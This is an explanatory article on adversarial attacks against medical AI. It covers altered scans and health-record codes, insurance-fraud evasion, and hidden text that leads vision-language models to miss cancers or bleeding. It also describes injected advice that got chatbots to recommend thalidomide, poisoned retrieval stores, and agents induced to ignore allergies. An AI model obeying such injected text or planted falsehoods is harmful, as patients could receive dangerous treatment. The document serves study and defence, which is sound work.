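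That figure counts services, not hospitals whose AI anyone could fool. For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues sent only a greeting and an echo request, so they did not test whether a stranger could read or alter images. They identified only 256 of the services as picture archives, and many of the others were general software inside printers, imaging devices and custom servers. Even an exposed archive matters to this kind of attack only if a model reads from it. The researchers also ran a decoy for 324 days, and most visitors who sent it an echo request never tried to take data. They suspect that skilled intruders recognised the decoy, but the visitors may not have been interested.

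Limited knowledge of the model is another obstacle for attackers. *CoRPA* considers it very unlikely that an attacker would have the internal details of a medical model. This is a fair assumption for a proprietary classifier, but less so when the vendor has built on a public encoder or tokenizer, because the attacker then has white-box access to that component. The less the vendor has retrained the component, the better an attack on it is likely to transfer to the vendor's model.

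The alteration also has to remain effective after whatever resizing and contrast adjustment the vendor applies. Wang and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide and Loughzali and colleagues images 256 pixels wide, and both added the perturbation at those sizes. An intruder in the archive would have to alter a full-size scan before the vendor's processing. Ono and colleagues' experience with a real ECG sensor suggests that some of the effect would be lost. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* leaves transfer between hospitals, scanners and independently trained models to future work, although a real attacker would often depend on it.

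An attacker who can already write to the image archive has simpler options than perturbing an image, such as swapping two patients' scans or forging a lesion. A perturbation is worthwhile mainly when the image has to pass a check by a person or another program. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays and retinal photographs are almost as individual as fingerprints, so software could detect an image taken from another patient, whereas a perturbed image still comes from the right patient.

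A dishonest clinic is a more plausible source of adversarially altered images than a hacker. Finlayson and colleagues describe a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They imagine an insurer that responds to such fraud by having a model confirm each diagnosis from a photograph. A dermatologist who takes and submits the photograph could alter it without breaking into any system, and could choose borderline cases in which a human reviewer would hesitate to call the model wrong. They would still need a perturbation that works on a model they cannot see, but they could learn a little about the model from each accepted or rejected claim.

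## Altered health records and billing codes

Insurance claims, like most of a patient's record, consist of codes, numbers and words. A diagnosis code is either in the record or not, so an attacker cannot change it slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel. Laboratory values can change by small amounts, but clinicians know what values to expect, and a false value may conflict with other entries. The attacker therefore has to find a few entries that change the model's answer, instead of spreading a tiny change over 150,000 numbers as in an image.

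Too many edits also make the record describe a different patient. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of adding hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who never had either. Other edits create entries that conflict with each other. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) notes that one hip fracture cannot be both open and closed, and that the codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes almost never occur together. The codes in each pair are next to each other in the coding system, so an attacker who picks a neighbouring code can easily create such a conflict.

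### A search among permitted edits

An edit can add, remove or replace a code, change a laboratory value, move a date or reword a note. In the notation used for evasion, the attacker's problem becomes:

choose a set of edits E to make L(w, x with E applied, y) as large as possible,

while E contains at most K edits, a clinician could believe each one, and the edited record does not contradict itself.

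An attacker with white-box access to a model can use gradients to find which entries in a health record most affect the model's output. But a small step along the gradient usually lands between two codes, which doesn't correspond to any real record. Attackers therefore mostly try different edits to the record and check how the model's score changes.

Take an invented model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days:

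z = 0.6 × (emergency admissions in the past six months) + 0.9 × (1 if the record has a chronic kidney disease code, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (creatinine − 1) − 1.2

Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function, measured here in milligrams per decilitre. z is converted to a probability p as in the sepsis score. Patients with p above 0.5 get nurse visits at home. One patient has no recent emergency admissions, no kidney code and a creatinine of 1.0, so her p is 0.23 and she gets no visits.

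Someone who wants her to have them could falsify her record by moving an old emergency admission into the six-month window, adding the kidney disease code, or changing the creatinine to 2.0. They will risk two edits at most. The record software flags a kidney disease code when the creatinine is normal, so they can safely add the code only if they also change the creatinine.

| Edits | z | p | Result |
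|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 0.23 | No visits |
| Date | −0.6 | 0.35 | No visits |
| Code | −0.3 | 0.43 | Contradicts the creatinine |
| Creatinine | −0.7 | 0.33 | No visits |
| Date and code | 0.3 | 0.57 | Contradicts the creatinine |
| Date and creatinine | −0.1 | 0.48 | No visits |
| Code and creatinine | 0.2 | 0.55 | Nurse visits |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.69 | Too many edits |

An attacker who always makes the best permitted edit next would change the date, then the creatinine, and get stuck at 0.48. To find the successful pair, they would have to try combinations of edits. This is easy with three possible edits, but a real record has too many combinations to try by hand. With 20 visits, about four codes per visit and ten possible substitutes for each code, there are about 3 trillion ways to swap five codes.

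### Experiments on risk models

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that required a search of about that size. The targets were three neural networks that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from real insurance claim histories. The attacking software had access only to the networks' outputs and could replace at most five codes, each with another from the same diagnostic category. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that favours choices that have worked before, partly to avoid the trap in the example above.

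The attack changed a correct prediction for an average of 12% of test patients in the heart failure data and about 15% in each of the other two sets. Success rates ranged from 3% to 27% depending on the network and the disease, compared with about 1% for random swaps. These rates are far below the near-total success of white-box attacks on images, partly because the number of swaps was limited. Raising the limit from five swaps to 15 against one heart failure network increased the success rate from 23% to 31%.

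In one case, software cut a patient's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33 by swapping three diagnosis codes. It replaced alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission, low back pain with a neck condition, and chronic airway obstruction with a form of chronic bronchitis. The new codes look reasonable to a stranger, but the patient's own doctor might notice the change from back pain to a neck condition.

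In one comparison, access to a network's internals gave attackers no clear advantage. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) describes a white-box method, which uses such access, that keeps the number of edits low. It cut a model's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the model identifies sick patients, from 0.5 to 0.08. But when Ye and colleagues ran it against one of their networks, it succeeded for 11% to 12% of patients, compared with 9% to 15% for their own black-box attack.

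Sun and colleagues altered measurements rather than codes. Their model predicted death in hospital from 19 vital signs and blood results over 48 hours, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. With white-box access, they changed the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients by altering 3% of the values, none by more than 15% of that measurement's range. Changing predictions from death to survival was harder.

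Each record held 912 values, so altering three per cent of them meant about 27 false entries. The method did not require these entries to be consistent with each other. Any two of blood acidity, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate determine the third, so a false value for one of them contradicts the other two. The researchers wanted to find measurements that staff should double-check, so they did not need the altered records to pass inspection.

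*SurvAttack* does more to keep altered records consistent. It adds or substitutes a code only if that code often accompanies the original code in real records, and a separate network checks that the edited history still resembles the old one. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used it on models that rank patients by how soon they will develop acute kidney injury, trained on data from a university medical centre with 77,809 patients. The attack reduced the share of comparable patient pairs that one model ranked correctly from 71% to 8%.

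That collapse required edits throughout a test set of 3,549 patients. The attack also used the patients' true outcomes to decide whose risk to raise and whose to lower, which a real attacker could only guess at. The effect on a single patient was more modest, with 11 edits to a record of 44 codes shortening the predicted time to kidney injury by just over a quarter. Heart attack was the diagnosis the software added most often, in 12% of attacks. A cardiologist would probably notice that change, although a network may rate the edited history as similar to the original.

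Attackers can also target the wording of a record. Hospitals bill from codes that staff assign after reading the discharge summary, and developers have built models to assign these codes automatically. Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, added typing errors to 1,725 summaries from MIMIC-III. With white-box access, they found the words that most affected the model's output and misspelled them, for example writing "tacheostomy" for "tracheostomy", a breathing hole in the neck. Thirty such errors in a summary of about 1,400 words cut the share of correct codes among the model's top five from 62% to 38%, while thirty errors in random words cut it only to 57%. The model treated words it had rarely or never seen as unknown, so a misspelling effectively deleted the word, though a spellchecker would undo much of this.

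Some newer systems use language-model agents that search health records themselves. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tested several such agents on 5,486 pairs of clean and noisy questions about hospital records. Their average success rate fell from 62.2% on the clean questions to 37.9% on the noisy ones. Nobody had optimised the noise against the agents, so this was a reliability test rather than an attack.

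### Payment as a motive

The best-known explanation of why anyone would attack these models comes from a 2019 *Science* article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, which argues that American health care already gives people a financial incentive to influence algorithms. Insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to decide which ones look unjustified. Doctors and hospitals want higher payments than insurers want to make. Doctors and hospitals also write the records used as input to the insurers' models, so they can influence the models without breaking into a computer system.

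Billing manipulation predates clinical AI models. Upcoding means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one provided, and the article calls it rampant. Some physicians exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in their earlier paper on medical images that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms.

Calling upcoding an adversarial attack stretches the term. An upcoded claim is itself false and would also deceive a human clerk, so it is closer to a forged tumour than to a perturbed scan. Still, the people with a motive to alter claims already have the access to do so, and many have spent years learning what an insurer will accept.

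Finlayson and colleagues expect the methods to become more sophisticated as insurers' software improves. A billing team could use an automated search to find combinations of codes that pay well and do not set off the fraud detector. Ordinary upcoding works and requires no mathematics, so billing teams have less reason to use such a search unless insurers get better at catching upcoding.

The article also leaves open when to act. It borrows the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers left many problems for users to solve later. Acting early could make medical AI more resilient, but it could also commit everyone to rules that target attacks that never happen and fail to prevent others.

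### Fraud, accepted practice and advocacy

Some of the article's examples involve no false statement. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome (code 277.7) in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to deny the claim. It recommended billing instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. Every code on the resulting claim is true and the patient gets covered, but the doctor has left out a true diagnosis because of its effect on the insurer's decision.

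In the article's hypothetical opioid example, a model reads a patient's notes and estimates the risk of opioid abuse. A doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and the risk drops from high to low. Lumbago is another word for low back pain, but abuse and dependence were separate diagnoses in the coding system of the time, so the second change is more than a synonym. Ye and colleagues' software later made a very similar change in its heart failure case.

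| Practice | Are the entries true? | How people choose them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upcoding | No | They bill for a more expensive service | Documented and common |
| Leaving out metabolic syndrome | Yes, but incomplete | They follow professional advice | Documented |
| Rewording a note to lower an opioid risk score | More or less | They look for words that lower the score | Hypothetical |
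| Code combinations that get past a fraud model | Either is possible | Software searches for them | Laboratory experiments |

An entry's truth matters most in deciding whether someone has committed fraud, but for the model's security it matters more whether they chose the entry for its effect on the output. An entry can pass one test and fail the other, as the metabolic syndrome advice shows.

Altering a record can do harm even when the doctor means well. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a physician who is certain that a patient desperately needs OxyContin and knows that the insurer's model will refuse it. If typing a certain phrase guarantees approval, doing so may be the best thing the doctor can do for that patient, especially if an appeal would take weeks. But the phrase also gets the drug approved when the doctor is wrong. Once it spreads among colleagues, the model no longer screens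 out patients for whom the drug is dangerous, and the next clinician to read the notes sees a description written for the insurer's software.

A workable distinction is that strategic documentation means choosing codes from experience or published advice, while an optimised attack means searching for edits by testing them against the model or a copy of it. Either can produce the same edit. Strategic documentation is everyday practice, but the 2019 article said that cutting-edge attacks had yet to be found in health care, and that still appears to be true.

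### Experiments on insurance fraud models

*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports that 99% of its fake claims passed as legitimate, but this result has little to do with medicine. The dataset has only 1,000 records and appears to come from car insurance, since its most important features include the size of the vehicle claim. The software also generated the fake claims from random numbers, whereas a dishonest clinic would need to disguise a particular bill for a particular patient.

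Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*. They used health insurance histories from 381,013 patients, 1.5% of them fraudulent, and tested attacks designed on one model against a simpler one. The most damaging attack, an existing method called HotFlip, cut the simpler model's accuracy by 92 percentage points, but it changed nearly half of each patient's sequence of codes. The drop in accuracy also includes honest histories made to look fraudulent, which would not help a fraudster, so it does not show how many fraudulent claims would go undetected.

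The same team tested simple defences in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020), again with health insurance data. The HotFlip attack scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 means that a single edit always changes the model's answer. The score fell to 0.03 after the target model trained on 5,000 altered examples. A separate detector distinguished histories altered by HotFlip from genuine ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. One of the team's own attacks was nearly undetectable, with an AUC of 0.52, but it scored only 0.01 on the first scale even before the extra training.

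In these experiments, researchers used their own models, which they could query as often as they liked. A clinic that wanted to test an insurer's model would have to submit real claims, wait for each decision, and leave a signed record of every attempt.

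## Hidden instructions and false documents in clinical language models

An attacker can try to mislead a language model with ordinary sentences, whereas misleading a risk model requires finding codes or numbers that change its score. Hospitals use language models to summarise letters, draft notes, describe images and answer questions about treatment, and people outside the hospital write much of the text these models process.

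Suppose a patient with a severe penicillin allergy arrives with a referral letter, which a model summarises for the ward doctor. The letter could contain a hidden command to leave out the allergy. Or it could falsely state that a specialist had ruled the allergy out, and the model could repeat the claim. An attacker could also plant a false guideline in the hospital's document store, so that the model recommends a penicillin to allergic patients. Researchers often call all three attacks prompt injection, but the differences matter for defence. For example, a filter that looks for commands will miss a false allergy history, which contains no commands.

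### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The sequence usually contains the developer's instructions (s), the clinician's question (q) and any documents (d). The model calculates

P(next token | s, q, d)

and builds its answer one token at a time. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give priority to their own instructions. But the same weights process every token, and nothing in the calculation stops words in d from acting on the answer as words in s do. Developers can't remove that influence altogether, because a summary has to depend on the letter. Database software can send a command and a patient's surname through separate channels, so that the surname never runs as a command. A language model has one channel and a learned tendency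 to treat some parts of it differently.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the injected text, from indirect injection, in which the text is in material the model reads for the user.

Software that extracts the words from a referral letter also picks up white text on a white background, which a doctor would not see. A vision-language model can read a sentence printed in the corner of a scan. A browsing tool may fetch parts of a web page that a browser does not display, and a search of the health record returns whatever staff or other software wrote there.

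### Hidden text in cancer images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested models on images from 18 patients with confirmed and highly visible cancers. The images included three each of liver CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, melanoma photographs, endoscopy pictures and stained tissue. The researchers asked the models to describe each image and, in 594 attacks, added text telling the models to report a healthy organ. The text appeared in the written prompt, in the image itself or in another image just before it. The table gives the share of cancers that each model missed.

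| Model | No attack | With injected text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Newer models have replaced all four models. The four were also bad at interpreting medical images even without an attack, and no hospital should have relied on one that missed 41% of obvious cancers. The increases are still large, and the attack took far less skill than the pixel perturbations in earlier experiments. The attacker needs only an image editor and a chance to alter the file, not a copy of the model or its gradients. Clusmann and colleagues point out that outside clinics often send scans to hospitals on unprotected discs.

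Faint text, meant to be hidden from people, worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the Claude models. The miss rate was 69% with bold text and 14% with faint text for Claude 3 Opus, and 58% and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faint text may have worked less well on the Claude models only because they could not read it, in which case later models that read faint text better would be easier to attack in this way.

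### False readings on surgical video

In July 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues published similar tests on video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 short clips and eight tasks: finding a sponge, a needle or a specimen bag left in the abdomen, detecting bleeding, detecting polyps, naming the stage of an operation, rating the surgeon's skill, and judging whether the surgeon had a safe view before cutting during gallbladder removal. The attack was either a false sentence in the written question or a small overlay in the corner of the video. The table gives the share of correct answers.

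| Model | No attack | False sentence | Overlay, first frame only | Overlay, last frame only | Overlay, first half | Overlay, whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

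The four models were tested in February 2026 in versions dating from February 2024 to June 2025, and all are now superseded. A single false frame in a 30-second clip nearly halved the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL.

Zhang and colleagues call these attacks prompt injection, but the added text gave no commands. In the bleeding task, for example, the overlay looked like the status line of a detection system that had found no bleeding. The model therefore had two conflicting pieces of evidence, and its answers often matched the written one. The false sentence is a less convincing test of security because it came in the user's question, and it is somewhat reasonable for a model to rely on a user's statement about a video. The overlay is closer to what an intruder could add between the camera and the model.

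The researchers looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. An overlay falsely indicating no bleeding throughout the clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 1.00 to 0.77. An overlay falsely indicating bleeding lowered its accuracy on clips without bleeding from 0.90 to 0.67. Qwen 2.5-VL almost always reported bleeding when the overlay indicated it, and its accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 0.70 to 0.03.

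The study also tested two overlays that a surgical team would be less likely to notice. One imitated an equipment readout, such as the gas flow during keyhole surgery, and the other was red text a fifth of the usual size. Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognised bleeding in 93% of runs with the imitation readout and 87% with the small text. o4-mini-high was right only half the time with either the imitation readout or the obvious overlay. Each figure comes from ten clips, each run three times. Getting one clip wrong in all three runs lowers the result by ten percentage points, so small differences between overlays mean little.

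Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. When the models had to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict, accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL, fell from 50% to 37% for o4-mini-high, and stayed at 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also made errors in the intermediate assessments, especially of flow and quantity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the overlay corrupts the model's perception of the scene rather than just its final decision. This is possible, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The models may instead have taken their conclusion from the overlay and written the steps to fit it.

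A surgeon watching the same video would see the bleeding regardless of the model's output. The sponge task is more worrying, because a team that trusts an automated count might close the abdomen with a sponge still inside.

### Text added between the patient and the chatbot

The South Korean study behind the AI Incident Database entry, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025), reported that attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). An attack counted as successful if the model made an unsafe or inappropriate recommendation in its fourth turn. The other 108 of the study's 216 conversations were controls with no attack, and the models made such recommendations in four of them.

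The researchers' program added the injected text to the patient's message on its way to the model, to imitate a compromised plug-in, browser extension or other software in between. Some of the text adapted a bad recommendation to the patient's situation, and some cited invented studies or guidelines. The conversations covered 12 scenarios, each run three times on each of three small commercial models, all now superseded. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations. By the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, 69.4% of the attacked conversations still contained the manipulated advice.

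Some scenarios were much more dangerous than others. Forty-five of the 108 attacks promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and all of them worked. The other 63 mostly involved opioids or drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, and 57 (90%) of them worked. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

Lee and colleagues then tried a refined thalidomide attack on larger models, in which code in the browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. It succeeded in five of five conversations with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models have also since been superseded. Five conversations with each model about one drug are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that cheap models were not the only vulnerable ones.

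The access this attack assumes weakens the practical conclusion. Malicious code that can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, without fooling the model. Injection would still have some advantages, because the model's later replies support the bad advice and adapt it to the patient. An app's supplier is perhaps a more plausible attacker than a browser extension. It already writes the hidden prompt, so a supplier with Practice Fusion's incentives would not need to inject anything. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* considers this case with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

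A single attack success rate gives equal weight to making a model recommend ginseng and making it prescribe thalidomide. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases, scores an attack's success separately from the clinical harm it would do. The two measures diverged across 13 models, and injections in retrieved documents led to a larger share of moderately harmful failures than injections in the user's message. A defence that makes a model refuse more often could therefore lower the attack success rate without preventing the most dangerous answers.

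### False facts in clinical notes

A false statement in a patient's notes can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. Depending on the model and settings, between 50% and 82% of the answers repeated or elaborated on the invention. A warning that the information might be wrong cut the average from 66% to 44%. Without the warning, GPT-4o, now superseded, did best, at 53%.

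Invented diseases are a convenient test because a careful reader could discover that they do not exist. A real attacker would be more likely to use a believable falsehood, such as a letter stating that a patient once tolerated amoxicillin. That statement is medically ordinary, so only the patient's history can show that it is false. A model that includes it in a summary has done what the doctor asked. Giving the model more medical knowledge would not fix this, and the hospital would have to check who wrote the statement and whether other records support it.

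A larger study in The Lancet Digital Health used false advice rather than false histories. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one bad recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. The researchers asked 20 models to identify anything incorrect or fabricated in these notes, in health myths from social media and in invented cases. The models accepted false information about 32% of the time overall, almost 47% of the time in hospital notes and 9% of the time in Reddit posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted this advice.

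Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the way a claim is written affects whether these models accept it more than its correctness does. The gap between the results for hospital notes and Reddit doesn't quite show this, because the false claims were also different. Popular myths have been debunked many times in text that models train on, while few people have written about cold milk and oesophageal bleeding. Tests that changed only the wording of the question are better evidence. In these, the models accepted more of the advice when the user claimed that a senior clinician endorsed it.

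Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted them more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually did so less than 25% of the time. Hospitals that run a small model on their own machines to protect patient data may therefore face a higher risk that the model will accept false entries.

### False documents in a retrieval store

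Retrieval-augmented generation was meant to make answers more reliable by basing them on checked documents. Its software first turns every document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents about similar things have similar numbers. It turns the query, which may be a question, an image or both, into an embedding as well. It then scores each document by cosine similarity:

score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

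The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system keeps the highest-scoring documents and sometimes passes them to a reranker, a second model that reads them and changes their order. The language model then writes an answer from the question and the documents that remain.

In an invented example, embeddings have just two numbers. A patient's X-ray has the embedding (1, 0), a genuine past case in the store has (0.8, 0.6) and a false one has (0.6, 0.8). The genuine case scores 0.80 and the false one 0.60, so the model receives the genuine case. If an attacker alters the false case's image until its embedding is (0.9, 0.44), its score rises to 0.90 and the model receives the false case instead.

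Reaching the model is only half of the attack, since the false document also has to change the answer:

share of answers changed = share of questions that retrieve the document × share of those answers that it changes.

A document that reaches the model for 5% of questions and changes 40% of those answers would alter 2% of all answers. Even that small share could affect patients every day in a busy hospital.

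Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, assumed that an attacker cannot open the store but can contribute to its routine updates. They added false pairs of chest X-rays and reports, some with synthetic images and some with reports that reversed the findings. The most damaging pairs looked similar enough for the search software to match them, but the image and the report contradicted each other. These pairs lowered LLaVA-Med 1.5's F1 score, which falls when a model adds false findings or omits true ones, from 58.0 to 47.1 on one dataset, and Qwen-VL's from 75.5 to 68.2 on another. With false images alone, both models scored about one point higher than without them. The losses from contradictory pairs occurred at the experiment's 35% setting, which appears to mean that over a third of the store was false, and an attacker would struggle to get that much past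 a curator. The paper's abstract gives LLaVA-Med's lowest score as 51.36, which does not match the 47.1 in its results.

A later attack, described in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), needed far fewer false entries. The researchers added 40, less than 1% of each store, without knowing what anyone would ask. Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings form clusters. The researchers sorted a sample of the store's images into 40 clusters, then used projected gradient descent to alter one image per cluster so that its embedding moved towards the centre, where many future queries were likely to land. The poisoned images were placed in the store and the patient's scan was left unaltered, unlike in *Medusa*, where the attacker altered the scan to misdirect the search.

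The accompanying reports had to be believably wrong, because models tend to reject or correct obvious errors. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite genuine reports to change the severity of a finding, replace a diagnosis with one that looks similar on an image, or change the recommendation from an immediate scan to a follow-up in six months. A radiologist could disagree with such a report without suspecting that it was malicious.

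On average the attack reduced performance by 8.78% across GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and LLaVA-Med, all of which newer models have superseded. On one set of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100, GPT-5 scored 61 without a document store, 73 with a clean one, and 63 or 67 with a poisoned one, depending on the search software. The poisoned store was still slightly better than none overall, but GPT-5 scored only 50 on the questions for which the search returned a poisoned entry. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, so the comparison is not exact, but the average clearly hides most of the harm to the patients concerned. Simple filters that looked for unusual images, unusual text or mismatched pairs barely reduced the share of searches that returned a poisoned entry.

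A store with one false document usually contains genuine ones on the same subject, so a model might notice the conflict. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, showed 21 models a patient case with a genuine and an altered version of a guideline, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, which are now superseded. They chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, where chance would give 50%. When the alteration removed a drug warning, they chose the altered version 61.7% of the time. They chose documents labelled as out of date in only 11.9% of cases.

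The order of the two documents made more difference than their content. The models picked the first one 72.7% of the time, so they identified the genuine guideline in 82.3% of cases when it came first but only 36.7% when it came second. This helps an attacker who can raise a false document's search score, as Yang and colleagues did, because many systems put the best match first. The rates for particular alterations are less certain than the overall result because the preprint's counts for them add up to 12,002, more than the number of decisions it reports. The models also had to pick one document, while a working system could show both to a doctor.

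A document store can contain hidden instructions as well as false facts. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes attacks that hid instructions in the metadata of X-ray records, which a similarity search then returned. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it pushed the output in the intended direction, for example by suppressing a COVID-19 finding or making the system run one of its software tools.

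### Agents that can place orders and edit records

An agent is a language model that can use software to carry out a task in several steps, so a hidden instruction could make it take a harmful action as well as write a wrong sentence. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated hospital record system, built on the same data standard that the main commercial systems support. Agents can read notes, laboratory results and prescriptions, and can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. After each step, the model receives the whole history of the task, including every document it has opened, before choosing its next action. A command in the first letter it reads can therefore influence everything it does afterwards.

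Hospitals have begun to use AI agents. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, done for Imprivata, which sells digital security. In the survey, 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them, but the results do not show how many of these agents can write to a patient's record. 72% of respondents said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval, so some hospitals may not know what their agents can do.

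The outside clinic that wrote the referral letter has no right to prescribe at the hospital. But if an agent that can place orders reads the letter, a hidden command in it lets the clinic use the agent's permissions. With a summarising model, a doctor would read the summary before prescribing, whereas the agent could order the drug, delete the allergy record that would have triggered a pharmacy alert and message the patient before anyone looked. Requiring a doctor to sign each order restores much of that protection, provided the doctor checks the order against the original letter and not the agent's summary.

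AI agents can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. Bettelheim writes that in 2024 an AI meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) contains the most recent medical tests in which the models are named. It covers agents built on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 was far better than GPT-5.2 at ordinary clinical tasks but not much safer. Optimised attacks in the user's message succeeded 60.9% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 70.3% against GPT-5.2. Optimised attempts to make agents ignore an allergy succeeded 66.7% to 86.7% of the time. There seem to be no published clinical results yet for the newer models that the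 leading companies were selling in late 2026.

Attacks in the user's message generally worked better than those in retrieved notes or tool outputs. This matters more when the user is a patient than when the user is a doctor. A hospital doctor who wants to place a dangerous order can usually do it without an agent. But a patient who talks directly to a prescribing system, as in Utah's renewal pilot, cannot write a prescription and may want one badly, so attacks on such systems are also more likely to come through the user's message.

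DTap also found that agents were comparatively hard to trick into violating privacy, though that result can depend on how a test defines a violation. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examines medical agents that open protected patient information but never mention it in their answers. The researchers varied the pressure on the agent, including through false claims of an emergency or of prior approval. A reviewer would have to check the log of what the agent opened, because nothing in the answer would look wrong.

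Changes to the record last longer than a bad answer. If a letter causes an agent to delete an allergy or add a diagnosis, deleting the letter will not undo the change. The next clinician and the next model will read the altered record as the patient's history, without the letter that caused the change.

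## Poisoned training data

The effect of a false training record on a model depends largely on how much correct data the training set contains about the same kind of case.

### How false examples change the weights

For each training record, the software compares the model's output with the recorded answer, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In the invented sepsis score, one record changes the lactate weight by

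−r × (p − y) × (lactate − 2),

where p is the model's probability of sepsis, y is the recorded answer (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis) and r is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step.

The model gave the septic patient with a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 100 a 0.79 probability of sepsis. If r is 0.1, training on the correct label raises the weight by 0.021. If someone has flipped the label to "no sepsis", the weight falls by 0.079. The false label moves the weight almost four times as far because the model's prediction was much further from it than from the true label.

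This advantage shrinks as training continues. As p falls, each correct record changes the model more and each false one changes it less. For patients whom the model cannot tell apart, p settles at the share of them labeled as having sepsis. If 1,000 such patients all had sepsis and an attacker flips 100 of their labels, p settles near 0.9 and the alert still goes off. Suppressing the alert would take more than 500 flipped labels. Label flipping therefore requires the fewest changes when it targets a narrow kind of case with few records, provided the model can distinguish that kind from the rest.

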